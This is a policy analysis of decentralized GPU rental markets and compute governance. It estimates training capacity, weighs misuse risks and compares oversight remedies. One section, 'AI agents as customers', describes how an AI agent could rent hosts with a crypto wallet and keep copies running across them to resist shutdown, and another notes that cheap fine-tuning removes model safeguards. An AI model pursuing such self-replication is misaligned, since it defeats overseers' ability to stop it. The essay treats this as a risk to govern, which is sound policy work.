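Governments often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. To get an upper bound for Akash, suppose one customer rents the entire network for 90 days. It had an average of 334 GPUs in early 2026, and the calculation treats them all as H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a speed for 16 H100s that works out to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, using 16-bit numbers. GPUs spend some of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds:

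334 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more.

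This table shows how long each run would take on 334 H100s and on a network of 10,000:

| Training run or threshold | Operations | 334 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 months | 10 days |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2.4 years | 29 days |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | 2 months |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 24 years | 10 months |
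| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 120 years | 4 years |

In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU threshold but less than a third of California's. io.net, with about 6,720 active GPUs, comes closest to that size, but many of them are gaming cards.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, is a useful comparison because it isn't a leading AI company. Its model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports 18 trillion tokens of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in total. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports slightly more data and 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, spread over three months on 11 racks of 72 GPUs. So a nonprofit with donated hardware was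 planning a run more than twice as large as Akash could manage, even under very generous assumptions.

Under realistic assumptions, Akash could supply much less compute. The 120 data-center GPUs that token holders were paying for in 2026 were together as fast as about 97 H100s, enough for 3 × 10²³ operations in 90 days. But some developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. That would double the upper bound, to a fifth of the EU threshold.

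Better methods also cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate Rahman cites. At that rate, matching a 2023 model that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Akash is too small for an anonymous customer to get anywhere near the leading companies, but a model trained there could still be harmful.

### Why scattered hosts would achieve less

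The upper bound assumes that the GPUs work together as well as they would in one building. Over the internet, groups of machines train separately between updates, so their copies of the model drift apart, which wastes some of the work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need six times the computing of a single data center to match its results.

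Under the same rule, the useful computing from Akash's 58 hosts falls by a factor of about 2.2, from 10²⁴ operations to less than half that. For 10,000 H100s in 10,000 different places, useful computing falls from 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations to about 5 × 10²⁴. Because the EU counts operations performed, a developer could cross its threshold and still get a model no better than one trained in a data center with half the threshold number of operations.

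Actual projects have been smaller. By Rahman's count, the largest published run using this family of methods was Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that earlier models trained across continents performed worse than others of similar size, though their developers were mainly trying to show that such training was possible. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could complete a much larger training run, but it would cost more than in a data center, and nobody has tested these methods at that scale.

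Networks that recruit machines specifically to train one model are a more likely route to a large run than a general marketplace. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated the useful speed of one such network, Templar, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, seven times the upper bound for Akash. It also estimated that the largest internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached 280,000 GPUs, far more than these marketplaces offer. Still, Epoch AI doubts that internet training will catch up with leading models this decade, because these projects would need to assemble so much hardware.

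The leading companies are also adding compute. The largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Akash would need five years to complete one, even if all its GPUs were H100s.

### Harm that takes only a few GPUs

None of these limits protects against someone who downloads a finished model. DeepSeek-R1 runs on 16 H100s, which would cost about $44 an hour at Akash's November price, or $2,100 for a weekend. Smaller models run on a single gaming card. A company that sells access to a closed model can look for dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but there may be nobody who can do this when a customer runs an open-weight model on a rented machine.

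Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. Safeguards on closed models may therefore give defenders about half a year before people can run similarly capable models without supervision.

Open models usually have safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can remove many of them. Fine-tuning needs very little hardware. For example, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens of new data takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is one twenty-millionth of the EU threshold and takes about 20 minutes on one H100. Only one person has to do this because others can copy the altered model, so stopping one rental does little if that model is already available to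 download.

Scattered machines also suit cyberattacks, since many copies of an AI agent can work on different targets without exchanging much data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that cloud companies may not reliably spot such misuse by looking for unusual amounts of computing. A security company testing a client's software could produce the same pattern as a criminal. The GPU's owner cannot tell who has permission to attack a system, and the hardware cannot detect it either.

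Avellar and Grunewald (2026) acknowledge in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the worst uses, including weapons development, may not require exceptionally large amounts of computing. The size of an order is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could cause, although a rented GPU isn't enough to make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill.

### What does anonymous rental add?

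Someone who wants a few GPUs has other options, and each leaves different evidence:

| Source of GPUs | What it takes | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a gaming card | The price of the card | The shop at the sale; usually nobody afterward |
| A lightly checked cloud | Often an email address and a payment card | The cloud company and the bank |
| A stolen account | A crime against its owner | The owner or cloud company, perhaps through the bill |
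| A direct lease on Akash | A wallet and tokens | The host; anyone can see the lease on the blockchain |

Anonymous rental adds very little to what people can already do with a model that fits on a gaming card. A home computer is more private than any of the rented options, and its owner can use it for years. A rule that covered Akash but left gaming cards on sale in shops would mostly inconvenience people who couldn't afford a card.

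Renting matters more when a job needs data-center hardware only briefly. Rahman uses a price of $25,000 for an H100, which would rent one on Akash for just over a year at the November rate. A customer can rent eight for a weekend for about $1,050, without spending $200,000 on chips or making a purchase that might attract attention. An ordinary cloud offers much the same hardware, but usually through a company that can close the customer's account.

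Governments and large companies have more options. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. If all of that money went to H100s rather than servers, it would cover up to 120,000 of them at $25,000 each. The best available counts for Akash and io.net add up to only about 7,000 GPUs.

Anonymous GPU rental therefore seems to add little danger now, mostly from short jobs that need more than a gaming card. The danger could grow if ordinary clouds started checking customers more carefully and the token networks didn't, because some of the people the clouds turned away would look for another seller.

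### AI agents as customers

A program can hold a crypto wallet as easily as a person can, because the wallet needs only a secret key, whereas a bank account normally belongs to a person or a company. Allen and colleagues list not needing a human owner as a possible advantage of crypto for AI agents, but they also warn that combining crypto with AI agents could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents".

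Software can already lease machines. At Akash's February competition, the agent that restarted failed services, which Javed identifies as AkashGuard, leased the replacement machines itself. Its developers chose the task and presumably supplied the money, so it wasn't operating independently. But an agent trying to keep itself running would need to take many of the same steps.

An agent would also need the weights of its own model and a steady income. An agent based on an open model could download the weights, while one based on a closed model would first have to get a copy from the company that made it. Renting one H100 on Akash costs about $66 a day, and renting 16 costs almost $1,050. If the money ran out, the host's software would stop the program.

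In an ordinary cloud, one company can shut down every machine on an account. On Akash, as long as the agent could pay, stopping it would mean finding each host and persuading them to shut it down. An agent with copies at ten hosts would keep running even if nine of them did so.

In tests published in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI models could complete some of the steps needed to obtain computing power but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved considerably since then, so those results are a weak guide to current abilities.

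Identity checks may be particularly useful here, because they require an agent to find a person to vouch for it. io.net has a weak version of this check, since agents must use a key from an existing account. The person might still be a paid front, or the agent might have stolen the key. An agent that leases directly on Akash needs neither a person to vouch for it nor a key from an existing account.

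Stewart cites an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. If many of them rent machines for ordinary work, hosts won't be able to treat an automated order as suspicious. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that identity checks suit large customers with long jobs much better than huge numbers of small automated requests. Checking an agent's owner once would be more practical than checking each lease.

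### Five possible remedies

In 2024 the main idea was to have cloud companies do the checking, as the Commerce Department proposed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that compute providers keep records and help enforce AI rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further and proposed that providers refuse to sell unverified users more than a set amount of computing, log everyone's use and report suspicious activity to the authorities.

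These proposals assume a provider that can see its customers and has staff to check them. A decentralized marketplace would have to divide the work differently:

| Remedy | Who would carry it out | What it would miss | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks above a size threshold | Marketplace companies and large hosts | Small jobs and split orders | Large customers hand over documents |
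| Screening at consoles and payment points | Console operators, card companies, exchanges | Direct leases and a reseller's users | Low if companies use data they already have |
| Duties on hosts | Hosts | Programs they can't read or understand | High if hosts inspect customers' work |
| Shared records | Marketplaces, clouds and a regulator | Accounts that nobody can link | Companies learn about each other's customers |
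| Controls in the chip | Chip makers and regulators | Older chips and the customer's identity | Reveals a machine's location |

### Identity checks above a size threshold

A threshold for identifying customers should count GPU-hours, since 100 GPUs can do as much work in an hour as one GPU can in 100 hours. If marketplaces had to identify anyone who used more than 10,000 H100-hours in a month, a customer could run 13 H100s continuously without being identified. Someone renting 334 would pass the limit within 30 hours, long before finishing a large training run.

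Running DeepSeek-R1 for a weekend takes only 768 GPU-hours, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 500 GPU-hours would cover it, but would also cover a student who runs one GPU for three weeks. Any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt someone who fine-tunes a small model for 20 minutes. A size threshold can therefore help with large training runs but not with most small-scale misuse.

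Avellar and Grunewald describe a thorough company check in which the seller collects the company's legal name, owners, senior executives, intended use and the location of the machines, then compares the names with government lists. They designed the check for chip exporters and, based on their own judgment rather than tests, rate it as moderately effective because a skilled buyer can hide behind other companies. A marketplace could use the same approach for its largest accounts, but Akash's protocol has no compliance department, so large hosts or the companies that bring them customers would have to do the checks.

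Tan suggests auditing a cloud company's customer checks when a renter passes a certain amount of computing. This would spare small customers the extra scrutiny, but someone would first have to add up each renter's rentals.

### Screening at consoles and payment points

Consoles are the easiest place to start adding checks, because their operators already have account details and network addresses. Overclock Labs could screen card customers on Console, and io.net could apply its blocked-country list to crypto payments as well as cards. Both could require a responsible person for each AI agent. AkashML and other resellers could check their own customers, whom hosts don't deal with directly.

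Screening would catch careless users and some sanctioned ones, but not a person who used someone else's identity. If it applied only to Console, the people who most wanted to avoid it could lease directly through Akash's protocol instead.

Exchanges could warn a marketplace about suspicious wallets, but that would spread financial information beyond the company that collected it. A customer flagged by mistake might lose access to computing without learning why. A marketplace that acts on such warnings should give customers a way to challenge them.

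*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that requiring clouds to verify who uses their machines and report it to the government would close the oversight gap. This is too optimistic for decentralized marketplaces unless the requirement also covers direct leases and resellers' customers.

### What hosts can reasonably do

A professional host can check wallet addresses, ask large customers for their names and keep records, but a person renting out a gaming card usually can't judge whether a program is meant to test security or break it. Requiring both to inspect their customers' work would also legally oblige them to use access that can expose private data, such as medical records.

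A narrower duty would be to end a lease after a credible report of abuse and keep the related records for a limited time. This intrudes much less on privacy, but it works only after someone has noticed a problem. The customer could soon run the same job elsewhere, so a host would need a safe way to warn others without publishing an accusation that might be false.

Akash earned less than $6 per new lease in early 2026, so a $1 customer check on each lease would take more than a sixth of that revenue. Checking each customer once and letting them reuse the result would be cheaper, and a zero-knowledge proof could let customers show they had passed without revealing their names to every host. But someone would still have to hold the original documents, and people could lend or sell their approval.

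### Confidential computing hides good and bad uses alike

Confidential computing can keep the host of a rented GPU from reading the data a customer sends to it. This protects a hospital's patient records, but it also protects someone using an AI model to plan an attack.

The host still knows roughly how long the job ran and how much data went in and out, and on Akash the containers come from a public registry. The host can't tell from any of this what a customer asked the model. A law requiring hosts to monitor content would therefore conflict with the protection they sell, or push them to stop offering it to anyone.

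One compromise is to vet customers more closely when they want to hide their work from the host. io.net already makes these customers contact its sales team, though it doesn't say how closely the team checks them. Attestation could also let an outsider confirm that the protected machine is running an approved program, such as a model server with a misuse filter, without seeing the hospital's data. This would require tamper-resistant hardware and someone to decide which programs to approve. People doing unusual but legitimate research might struggle to get approval.

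### Shared records for split orders

A customer can stay below a threshold by dividing an order among several sellers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering rules. No single seller would see anything unusual, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that clouds share information, as American banks can when they suspect money laundering.

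Under their plan, each company would calculate and report twice a year how many operations a customer had used. A 90-day training run could start and finish between reports, so a marketplace would need to send warnings much sooner. It could share only totals, not what the customer was running. But competitors could learn a lot about each other's plans from a list of who is renting large numbers of GPUs, so it would be better for a regulator or another neutral party to keep the list than for the cloud companies to do so.

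Akash has an unusual advantage because its leases are already public, but they don't show which wallets belong to the same customer. A list linking wallets to customers would make split orders easier to catch. It would also let anyone with access to the list reconstruct a customer's entire rental history.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises another difficulty, which is that customers may be able to disguise training as other work. Shared records can expose a training run divided among sellers only if each seller can recognize training on its own machines.

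### Controls in the chip, and outside it

A chip can help prove where it is by replying to a signed message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Nvidia has been developing its own version, and in March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

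Location checks would help find smuggled chips, but a chip in Norway would still appear to be in Norway when someone in Iran was renting it. The checks would also miss older cards without the feature. A false result could get an honest host into trouble, and some owners would object to a chip that regularly reports where it is.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor outside the chip that measures the electric current the chip draws. The system learned the patterns of permitted work, then checked for anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted tasks, usually within about three seconds. Since the sensor doesn't read the computer's memory, it might also work when confidential computing hides the data.

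The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a network of 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, far too many to investigate by hand. Somebody would also have to install and guard a sensor in each host's building, which is much easier in a data center than in thousands of homes. The experiment treated inference as permitted work, so the sensor would not flag a harmful request to a trained model.

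### Objections to tighter checks

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a 2024 objection that customer checks conflict with other regulations, including privacy rules. The paper also questions whether monitoring customers' activities more closely would be legal or affordable at the necessary scale. These objections are strongest against inspecting everyone's work and weaker against checking the few customers who rent hundreds of GPUs, most of whom probably sign contracts in their own names already.

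Another objection, which *Beyond Training* attributes to a researcher named Alexander, is that open-weight models have made controls on computing partly obsolete. This is persuasive for small jobs, because anyone can download a finished model and run it on their own GPU, but much less so for training a new leading model, which still takes far more hardware than these marketplaces have.

Tan worries about the wider effects of restricting cloud access. Checks would raise costs and might encourage foreign data centers to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones. Other governments may resent American rules that apply inside their borders, and the Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to enforce its hardware controls. American intelligence agencies could also find it harder to see what Chinese companies are doing.

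Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check can be useful even if people can evade it, because each obstacle makes evasion slower and more expensive. This is a good argument for screening accounts and checking large orders, which need few new powers or machines. It doesn't justify every check, though. Demanding a passport for a 20-minute rental would collect sensitive documents from many harmless people, while someone determined to misuse a small model could buy a gaming GPU instead.
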